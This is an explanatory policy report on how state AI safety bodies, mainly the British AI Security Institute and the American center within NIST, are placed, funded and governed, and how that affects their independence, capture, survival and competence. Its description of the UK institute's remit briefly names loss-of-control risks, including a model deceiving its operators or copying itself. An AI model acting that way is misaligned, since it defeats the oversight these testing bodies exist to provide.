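# How the institutional design of state AI safety bodies affects their independence, capture, survival and competence

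## What is a state AI safety body, and what can its designers choose?

A state AI safety body is a government organisation whose main task is to test, study or oversee advanced AI systems for serious risks. Those risks include AI systems that help people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, and systems that escape their operators' control. The British government founded the first such body, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States, Japan and the European Union followed within months, and at least six other governments have since. Most of these bodies are small units within or under a ministry, and in most countries AI companies voluntarily let them examine models.

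Each founding government had to decide where in the state to put the body, what legal basis to give it, how to fund it and who could give it orders. Research on central banks, regulators and other public agencies examines whether such decisions affect how independent an agency is, whether the industry it oversees comes to steer it, how long it survives and how competent its staff are. The AI bodies are about three years old at most, and their record is too short to settle these questions, so much of the evidence has to come from older agencies in other fields.

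### What the bodies do

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on making them safe, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The evaluations were to cover misuse by attackers, wider harm to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. Under this plan, the institute "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one.

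They argued that the state should do this because companies did most of the testing of their own models, to no common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and does pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines an AI model before its developer makes it available.

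The American counterpart sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Its tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, overlap with the British ones but are more commercial. The center evaluates models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements with developers. It also assesses rival countries' systems, acts as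 industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

Some American testing happens elsewhere. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) put the National Security Agency first among the agencies responsible for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

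Other governments combine these functions differently. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, Japan's institute has published guides to evaluation and to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Australia's AI Safety Institute tests models and gives technical advice to the regulators who enforce existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and online safety. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, also helps to enforce the EU's AI Act.

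### How they spread from Bletchley

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that had operated since April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It was made permanent on the occasion of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Governments at the summit agreed to share test results where they could do so safely, and to support a joint report on the state of the science. Japan's Cabinet Office says the summit prompted the creation of the British and American institutes, and dates the American and Japanese ones to February 2024. According to a transcript from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, industry minister Tim Ayres told journalists that Australia's later institute honoured a commitment from the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024.

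In 2024 the institutes formed an international network. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its title and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, including Kenya but not India.

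According to the OECD, the British institute served as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Because these governments copied one another within eighteen months, their institutes can't be compared as independent tests of institutional design, and a weakness in the British institute could appear in all of them.

### The four design choices

Placement is where a body sits in government. It can sit inside a ministry, as the British institute does in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or under a ministry at arm's length. It can also sit at the centre of government, close to the prime minister or president, or outside the ministries altogether. The secretariat of the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) sits at arm's length in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry and the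 Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work.

The department that hosts a safety body brings its own mission and resources. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in summer 2026 that some members of Congress had discussed moving CAISI, the American center, from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety. Energy has national-security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. War and State have staff who know military use and diplomacy.

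Statutory footing means that an act of the legislature establishes a body's existence, duties or powers, so that the executive alone cannot lawfully abolish them. An act can establish one of these without the others. The American center currently has no formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop, a trade publication on federal technology, pointed out. The House Science Committee's bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would secure the center's existence by amending a 2020 law to establish an AI center. By Transformer's account, the bill would otherwise let the center continue doing much the same work as now. It would not require any company to submit a model.

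Budget form is how a body is funded. The money can come from a yearly vote of the legislature, a multi-year commitment, fees for the body's services, or a levy, which is a compulsory charge on the industry it oversees. In the United States, Congress passes one law to permit a sum (authorisation) and a separate law to provide it (appropriation). FedScoop reported that a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Had Congress passed that bill, the center would still have received no extra money until Congress appropriated it. The smaller bill from the Science Committee would authorise no more than $20 million, the ceiling that a House procedural rule imposed.

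The reporting line determines who instructs the body, who sees its findings first and who can stop it from publishing them. It often follows from placement, but it can change while placement stays the same. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to have three senior officials of the center answer to two White House officials. A month later, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press quoted critics who feared the White House would alter or mute the center's findings, and others who thought closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. The center itself was still a unit of the Commerce Department.

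### Three common forms

In practice, governments choose from a few familiar designs. The most common is the ministry unit, whose head reports to a minister through the ordinary hierarchy. One example is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. It has a statutory basis and can order recalls, so being inside a ministry does not by itself make a body legally weak.

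An independent agency is a public body whose leaders are legally protected from direct instruction or easy dismissal by ministers or the president. A 1998 act gave the Bank of England this independence in monetary policy. The Treasury sets the Bank's inflation target but can direct interest rates only in extreme economic circumstances. The governor serves a single eight-year term, which a government cannot cut short merely because it dislikes a decision.

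When governments are in a hurry, they tend to set up a taskforce. This is a unit with a defined task, usually created without a statute, that they expect to close or merge into another body. For example, British ministers created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines, recruited a venture capitalist to run it, and moved its functions into permanent health bodies in 2022.

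Describing these bodies as independent can be misleading. None of the ten in the table below is legally an independent agency. The Associated Press called the American center "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but no law protects its director from removal, and the administration removed one within days of the appointment in April 2026.

### How things stand in late 2026

For Canada, France, India and Singapore, the entries give the terms on which governments founded the bodies in 2024 and 2025.

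| Body | Host | Legal basis | Source of money | Power to compel AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Science ministry | Ministerial decision, no statute | Ministry budget, £66m a year | None |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Executive decision, no statute; a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 | Appropriation of $10m a year, plus a $10m federal loan over two years | None; voluntary agreements |
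| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act | EU budget | Yes: the Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | IPA, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | Government decision, no statute of its own | Government budget | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Government budget | None of its own; the science ministry can investigate |
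| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, no statute | Government research funding | None |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry, with outside research partners | Government decision, no statute | C$50m over five years | None |
| France: INESIA | A group of existing public bodies, steered from the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision, no separate legal entity | Its members' budgets | None |
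| India: AI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Government decision, no statute | The mission's budget | None |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Government decision, no statute | Government budget, A$29.9m pledged | None; it advises regulators |

Public money funds all ten bodies, and none relies on a levy. Only the EU and South Korean bodies have a basis in legislation, and only the EU's testers work within an organisation that has broad power over the developers of the most advanced models.

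The last column needs care, because a state may hold powers that its testing body does not. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reported that the center appeared to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the decision. American officials can therefore stop a model's distribution, but the people who test models do not make that decision. Testing itself remains voluntary in the United States. Executive Order 14409 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing.

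Some entries may soon be out of date. Japan's institute issues no fines or approvals, as JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* explains, and the prime minister has spoken of expanding it to roughly 200 staff, about the size of the British one. But on 27 November 2026 a Japanese government panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's authority under the AI law and add penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Australia's government, by contrast, rejected a standalone AI law when it pledged the A$29.9 million, according to AAP, the Australian news agency.

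Comparisons of the bodies' sizes are rough. The Associated Press put the American center's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times as much. Much of the difference arises because Transformer counted half of the loan as this year's money. Headcounts are also hard to compare. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 people at Japan's institute and more than 200 at the British one, 90 of them specialists, but the Japanese figure includes staff who also hold posts elsewhere.

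### The four outcomes and how researchers measure them

Independence has two meanings, which researchers measure separately. Formal independence is a body's legal protection from political control. To measure it, researchers read the statute and check a fixed list of features: who appoints the head and for how long, on what grounds a minister may dismiss that person, who approves the budget, and whether ministers can overturn decisions. They score each feature from 0 (full political control) to 1 (full protection), then average the scores, sometimes with weights, to produce an index. A ministry unit with no statute would score near 0.

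De facto independence is how far a body makes its decisions in practice without political or industry control. This can't be read from a statute, so researchers infer it from behaviour. Those who study central banks count how often the governor changes, reasoning that a government that replaces governors every year or two probably controls the bank, whatever the law provides. Turnover is easy to measure, but it is a rather noisy indicator. At the American center, one director lost the job within days in 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then took over as acting director. But the British institute also lists an interim director, and nobody has reported a political dismissal there, so turnover is informative only alongside the reasons for each departure.

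Capture means that a public body is steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it oversees. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because a decision that pleases companies may also be the right one. Researchers use indirect signs, such as the share of staff who come from the industry or leave for it, records of who meets whom, and how closely decisions follow companies' submissions.

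These signs are hard to interpret in AI bodies. The British institute presents its leaders' past work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as proof of expertise, but someone studying capture would count it as a warning sign. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support. That request is also ambiguous, because a company may want a competent examiner or one that owes it something.

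Survival looks simpler to measure because an abolition usually has a date. Researchers use founding and closing years to calculate the hazard rate, which is the chance that a body existing at the start of a year is abolished during it. If 200 agencies exist on 1 January and the government closes 6 of them that year, the hazard rate is 3 per cent. Small differences in this rate add up over time, so about 74 of every 100 bodies would survive ten years at a constant 3 per cent, but about 54 would at 6 per cent.

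It is hard to decide when a body has ended. The American center has had three names but has tested models throughout, so a researcher who counted each renaming as an abolition would wrongly record two. Some failures are also easy to miss. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, noted that Australia's government spent 15 months and A$200,000 convening an AI expert body and then scrapped it. A list drawn from agencies' annual reports could easily omit that body.

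Technical competence is the ability to examine advanced systems well enough to find what matters. It can be judged by inputs, which include the number of technical staff and their experience, pay and access to computing power, or by results. Transformer reviewed the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models and found that they credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none.

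Yet the same article described the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. The administration had stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, so the public record probably understates what its staff can do. When politicians control what a body may publish, it is hard for outsiders to tell a lack of competence from a lack of independence.

### The selection problem

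Politicians tend to give strong structures, such as a statute, to bodies that they already want to last. So even if researchers measure all this well and find that bodies with a statute outlast bodies without one, it might be wrong to advise every government to pass a statute. Political support, rather than the statute, may explain the difference.

For example, in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to put the National AI Research Resource into statute (Roll Call, 2026). The resource, which began as a pilot programme in 2024, gives researchers shared infrastructure for AI work. If the bill becomes law and the resource still exists in 2040, it will appear in a dataset as a statutory body that survived. But the programme had good prospects even without a statute, because no committee member from either party voted against it.

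A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 bodies, 50 have strong political backing and 50 have weak backing. Over ten years, 90 per cent of the well-backed bodies and 40 per cent of the others survive, whether or not they have a statute. Legislators grant statutes to 40 of the well-backed bodies and 10 of the weakly backed ones. Of the 50 bodies with a statute, 40 survive (36 well-backed and 4 weakly backed), or 80 per cent. Of the 50 without one, 25 survive (9 well-backed and 16 weakly backed), or 50 per cent. A researcher who did not know about the backing would wrongly conclude that statutes raise survival by 30 percentage points.

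The bias can also run the other way. Legislators sometimes protect a body because they expect its enemies to come to power. Transformer, for example, argued that a statute would help keep a hostile administration from getting rid of the American center. If this motive is common, threatened bodies are overrepresented among those with statutes, and a simple comparison with other bodies makes statutes look less protective than they are. Which motive dominates is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between countries and periods.

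The other design choices have the same weakness. The British institute reports both generous funding and "backing from No. 10", the prime minister's office. The funding may explain the institute's competence, or a prime minister's interest may have both secured the funding and attracted the recruits.

Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing bodies that had similar support when they were founded. They cannot observe that support directly, but can estimate it from the size of the founding vote or the party balance in the legislature. They can also follow each body through a change of government, when the politicians who wanted it have left office but its structure remains. The British and American institutes have both been through such a change. Neither had a statute at the time, so a difference in statutory protection cannot explain why they fared differently.

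## Why did the British and American institutes fare differently inside ministries?

The British and American institutes started from nearly the same position. Both were units inside ministries, had no statute, and tested models by agreement with companies. By late 2026, the British institute had moved to the centre of government and was writing directly to the prime minister. The American center had lost two directors between April and July, and had played little part in its government's most drastic decision about an AI model. Their shared legal form cannot explain this difference. The remaining possible explanations are money, personal links to people in power, the political system and the attitude of the government in office.

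The two bodies are placed slightly differently within their ministries. The British AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of its ministry, while the American center is one level further from the minister, inside NIST, which has its own director.

### The American center inside NIST

The Commerce Department created the American institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It named the first director in February 2024, which probably explains why Japan's government gives a later founding date. The institute's parent agency, NIST, had about 3,400 employees and long experience of writing technical standards with industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help with the institute's guidelines, but Elon Musk's xAI did not.

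President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety as soon as he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived the revocation, but soon neither it nor NIST had a permanent director. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 NIST employees.

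Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, explained why the reported dismissals at NIST could end the American institute. The administration was targeting staff who were still on probation, which typically lasts a year in US agencies, and the institute was so new that this included most of its staff. A rule unrelated to AI would therefore have affected the AI testers more than almost anyone else at NIST. Any new unit in a large agency runs this risk, whatever its minister thinks of it.

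Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had commented on the reports when Meyer wrote. The institute survived, and in summer 2026 two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing advanced models, as it had under Biden.

The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing a few weeks before the reports. He wanted light-touch standards like the ones NIST had developed for cybersecurity. When he renamed the institute in June 2025, he kept its testers but changed its public purpose. According to Mitchell, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that the center would evaluate and enhance American innovation. So the administration's first year looks more like an attempt to redirect the institute than to close it.

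The following April it intervened in the choice of director, and accounts conflict. The Commerce Department told Mitchell that it selected someone else while Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently Anthropic, was still completing the paperwork for the job. A department official said it had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer reported instead that the White House removed Burns four days into his tenure, partly because of its antipathy toward Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

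The two versions differ on whether Burns had started and who made the decision. In both, someone above NIST reversed the appointment within days. NIST's scientific standing did not protect the post.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a public reason, so his departure can't be counted as a second political dismissal.

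During Fall's short tenure, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic took both off the market. The center is part of that department and employs people specifically to assess such models. Yet Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described other officials as mattering far more in the decision. Lutnick signed the letter. When Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, it dealt with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for testing AI. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Fall, meanwhile, was holding technical meetings in Washington.

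Transformer added that officials had briefed Fall on what the model could do, and that Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. It also found the center peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Both outlets relied heavily on unnamed sources, and officials' private advice leaves few traces, so the center may have mattered more than outsiders could see. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, noted that Lutnick lifted the controls by the end of June, saying that Anthropic's safety plans satisfied him. But the pattern continued in July, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate responses to software weaknesses. Its announcement named the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security among the participants, but not the center.

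In the autumn the administration moved toward having the center's senior officials report informally to the White House, which may give them the access they lacked in June.

### The British institute loses its host

The British institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was almost as new as the institute itself. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had created the department in February 2023. After Labour won the July 2024 election, the new ministers kept both the department and the institute.

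The British government renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave the official reasons in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said freedom of speech and bias were not central to the institute's work and that his department dealt with them elsewhere. Kyle also announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

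Many press accounts presented this as a sharper break. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech, while quoting Kyle's assurance that its work "won't change". Both descriptions are overstated. The government's 2023 founding plan had included tests for wider harm to society, so security had not been the institute's only concern. But Kyle warned in his statement that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, which kept one of the most important safety questions in scope.

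AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the renaming on different grounds. It objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory, which AI Now read as a turn toward using advanced AI in defence and national security, and warned that such systems have serious security weaknesses. If AI Now was right, the closer ties gave the institute influence but made it somewhat less independent of a part of the state that wants to use the technology.

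Kyle did not need anyone's permission to make these changes. In a letter to Parliament (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*), he wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly. The British institute was therefore under direct ministerial control too. Ministers used that control to widen the testing programme, but no rule would have stopped them from narrowing it.

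In July 2025 the junior minister Clark was asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, and the institute's legal form did not change. From September 2025 the institute was one of six responsibilities of Kanishka Narayan, a minister of the lowest rank, according to the government's page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*. The others included semiconductors and the Intellectual Property Office.

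Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT the next day. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and digital services to the culture department. The institute went to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) put it in the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. But a press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, put it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two descriptions overlap because the new office combines the prime minister's own staff with the core of the Cabinet Office.

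Narayan kept responsibility for the institute, was promoted and gained the right to attend Cabinet, but his job is now split between two departments. His official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists the institute and AI strategy under the Cabinet Office, and AI policy and support for the AI industry under the business department.

Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce in the same office as the institute, to drive growth and spread AI through public services. The British institute could therefore face the same conflict between growth and safety that some members of Congress worry about at the Commerce Department.

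### What critics and defenders said of the move

The institute's own chair, Ian Hogarth, publicly criticised the new prime minister's reorganisation plan. Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) quoted him as saying that such reorganisations "basically distract departments for a year" and that DSIT was one of the few departments visibly delivering. He also warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*. Nobody has reported any penalty for his criticism, which suggests that the institute has some standing.

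Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and his successor Keir Starmer on AI, called DSIT's abolition a big mistake. Clifford later took a senior post at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency, and Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers how they would manage the conflict of interest. The trade groups techUK and Startup Coalition predicted that abolition would cause a loss of momentum. Onwurah argued that the departments inheriting DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026).

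Dunlop made the most detailed case against abolishing DSIT in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She conceded that DSIT had struggled for influence at first, but said it had just got through its early troubles. It could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's own digital services, whereas the AI minister was now supported by two departments, neither of which ran those services. She also doubted that a place at the centre of government would help the government to adopt AI, since the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other ministries when it sat in the Cabinet Office. Reorganisations of this kind can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity.

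The Institute for Government supported a stronger centre of government. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reported that its chief executive, Hannah White, called the new office "long overdue" and that one of its commissions had recommended such an office in 2024. The government could have created the office without abolishing DSIT.

Ministers defended the change as a promotion for AI. Ruth Anderson told the House of Lords that technology was moving so fast that it needed a dedicated minister at the Cabinet table, Computer Weekly reported. When Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked what would happen to the institute, the government answered that AI now affected all areas of policy and should not stand apart from them. In City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, Dom Hallas of Startup Coalition called the abolition clearly bad, but thought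 that Narayan might make up for it in Cabinet.

In *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*, Hillman argued that any division of government creates awkward boundaries. He thought it matters more whether the people in charge are competent and whether the prime minister and the Treasury listen to them.

Most of this argument concerned universities, start-ups and digital services. Few people on either side discussed whether the move would make the institute better or worse at testing models. Its first months after the move do not answer that question, because the losses Hogarth feared, of staff and of a year's attention, would take longer to appear.

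### Testing the four explanations

Money is the simplest explanation. The British institute is far better funded and, by Transformer's count, has more than three times the American center's staff. A larger team can test more models for longer, which may well explain why AI companies credit the British institute with more discoveries.

But a bigger budget would not have kept Burns in his job. Lack of money did not keep the center out of the June decision either, since it seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it. No one was obliged or inclined to use the results. Funding also depends partly on political support, so it is hard to treat as a separate cause.

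Personal links explain more of the British institute's influence. Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she shared responsibility for its tests and could take the findings straight to the prime minister. The interim director appointed in September 2025 had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

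The British institute had all these links while it was still a directorate of DSIT under a junior minister, so it did not need a place at the centre of government to gain access to the prime minister. The American center had technical staff of comparable reputation, but none of its leaders was also an adviser to the president. By June 2026 the officials he listened to were cabinet members and White House staff.

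Links of this kind depend on individuals, and Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and that the prime minister would get a new AI adviser in due course.

The AI Security Institute kept its access for at least the next two months. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always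 keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

The letter is good evidence that the institute can reach the prime minister, but weaker evidence that it is independent, because its warning supported what Burnham wanted to say that day. An unwelcome finding would be a better test of the institute's independence.

The political system could explain why the American center's leadership was more exposed to politics. A new American president replaces thousands of officials, while most British civil servants stay when the government changes. Transformer suggested that differences between the two governments might prevent the United States from copying the British model.

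In other respects, though, the British system offers less protection. A prime minister can reorganise ministries without an act of Parliament, which is how Burnham could abolish DSIT on his second day. NIST was established by legislation, so a president cannot lawfully abolish it without Congress. But the security of the host did not decide the fate of the unit inside it. The American center lost influence even though NIST survived, while the British institute gained standing as DSIT disappeared.

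The remaining explanation is the attitude of the government in office. The best test is the American center before and after January 2025. The political system and the center's host, legal form and voluntary agreements with companies stayed the same, and only the administration changed. Within five months the center had lost its director, faced a threat to most of its staff, and received a new name and purpose. The political system and the center's legal form therefore cannot explain these changes.

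But by June 2026 the same administration was worried enough about one company's models to restrict them, so "hostility to AI safety" is too simple a description of the new attitude. In Burns's case, the administration seems to have objected to Anthropic, and it ignored the center's testers at a time when it cared a great deal about what they were testing.

British governments also became less interested in safety in 2025. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the declaration on responsible AI at the Paris summit that February, days before it renamed the institute. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham had once said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI. Still, three prime ministers from two parties kept the institute, and none was hostile to it.

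The government's attitude and its personal links to the institute therefore explain the difference better than money or the political system does. These two factors tend to occur together, since a prime minister who values an institute's work is more likely to appoint an adviser from it, and two countries are too few to separate their effects. The British institute has not yet faced a hostile prime minister, so its better treatment does not show that its design would protect it from one.

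### Should the American center leave NIST?

The center's small role in the export controls encouraged members of Congress who already doubted that NIST was the right host. Their proposals differ in how far from NIST they would move the center.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026, would keep the center in NIST for now. It would also order a study of whether to move the center to another Commerce office or make it a standalone agency within the department, and whether it needs more money and authority. The draft Great American AI Act goes further. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license and supervise independent organisations that audit AI models. The most advanced developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations.

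The third proposal would move the American institute from Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy seems the best fit on technical grounds because of its national-security expertise and supercomputing agreement.

The Department of War would be the riskiest host for the center. Its secretary has declared Anthropic, a leading AI developer, a security risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. If the center moved there, Anthropic would have to give unreleased models to a unit under that secretary to keep participating, and outsiders would have reason to doubt any unfavourable finding about them. The agreements to share models are voluntary, so a company that distrusted the new host could withdraw.

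An institute can get the expertise it needs without moving to another ministry. The British institute stayed in a science ministry and gained access to defence scientists, cyber specialists and the Home Office through partnerships and joint teams. It could therefore use their knowledge without taking on a military or policing mission, though some observers, such as AI Now, think even a partnership goes too far.

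Moving the center to another department also may not give it more influence. In June 2026 it already belonged to the department that imposed the controls, yet its evaluations seem to have counted for little. An Energy Department unit would have had to persuade the same cabinet members and White House staff from outside that department. Legally requiring officials to consult the center before they restrict or release a model would address the problem more directly, whichever department the center belonged to.

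In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an independent industry body to set standards for advanced AI. His model was FINRA, the American organisation through which securities brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Сизов observed that the government had given the center much the same mission. Hassabis's proposal would move the work beyond the reach of a White House that wants to choose the director, but closer to the companies under examination.

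Transformer expected no move out of NIST soon, much less to another department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, thought Congress might do nothing for a while and then act quickly after an alarming incident. Legislators who act quickly after an incident tend to choose a design that has already been written, so the committee's study is more important than it looks.

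### General evidence on placement

Much of this debate assumes that distance from ministers changes how officials behave, and Norwegian researchers have tested this. Norway has small ministries with many agencies below them, and its officials have answered similar questionnaires every ten years. In *Political Leadership and Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Morten Egeberg and Jarle Trondal (2009) compared how much weight officials gave to signals from political leaders in the 1986, 1996 and 2006 rounds. Each round had more than a thousand respondents from ministries and more than a thousand from agencies.

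Agency officials gave them significantly less weight than ministry officials did. The difference remained when Egeberg and Trondal controlled for officials' tasks, their rank and how politically contentious their field was, so it is unlikely to arise just because agencies employ junior people who do uncontroversial work. It also appeared across two decades of changing fashions in public administration.

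Physical distance seems to matter much less. *Agencification and Location* (2011) compared Norwegian agencies inside and outside the capital and found little difference in their autonomy or influence.

The 2009 study also found that officials paid more attention to politicians when their field was contentious, as AI now is in both countries. Agency officials also paid more attention to the ministry when it had more staff working on their subject, perhaps because such a ministry can form its own view and follow up on its instructions. Burnham's new AI Taskforce might have that effect on the British institute, since it gives the prime minister's office a second group working on AI.

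The American center's recent history suggests that it is no better insulated than the British institute, although these findings alone would lead one to expect that it was, because it sits inside an agency and the British institute sits inside a ministry. The surveys do not contradict that history. They measured what officials give weight to, and a center whose staff judge models on technical grounds alone can still lose its director to a decision made above them. The surveys also covered Norway, which has an established civil service and little tradition of replacing officials when the government changes. Norwegian officials can therefore give a minister's wishes less weight, which American officials may not be able to do.

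Distance from ministers may also make it harder for officials to get politicians to listen, an effect the questionnaires could not measure. The British institute could contact the prime minister directly and did so, while the American center's evaluations did not leave the laboratory during the weeks when they mattered most.

Advocates of agencies usually promise better performance too. In *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*, Sjors Overman and Sandra van Thiel (2016) tested across 20 countries whether states that had handed more tasks to semi-autonomous agencies had more productive and efficient public sectors. They found no such gains, and the effects they did find were negative.

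A comparison of 20 countries can't rule out every other national difference as an explanation. Struggling governments may also have created more agencies in the hope of improving, which would make agencies look worse than they are. And the measures cover whole public sectors, in which schools, hospitals and tax offices far outweigh any laboratory. The study is a good reason to doubt that agencies generally perform better than ministries, but it offers little guidance on a testing body with about a hundred specialists.

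## Why do governments create independent agencies, and does the law make them independent?

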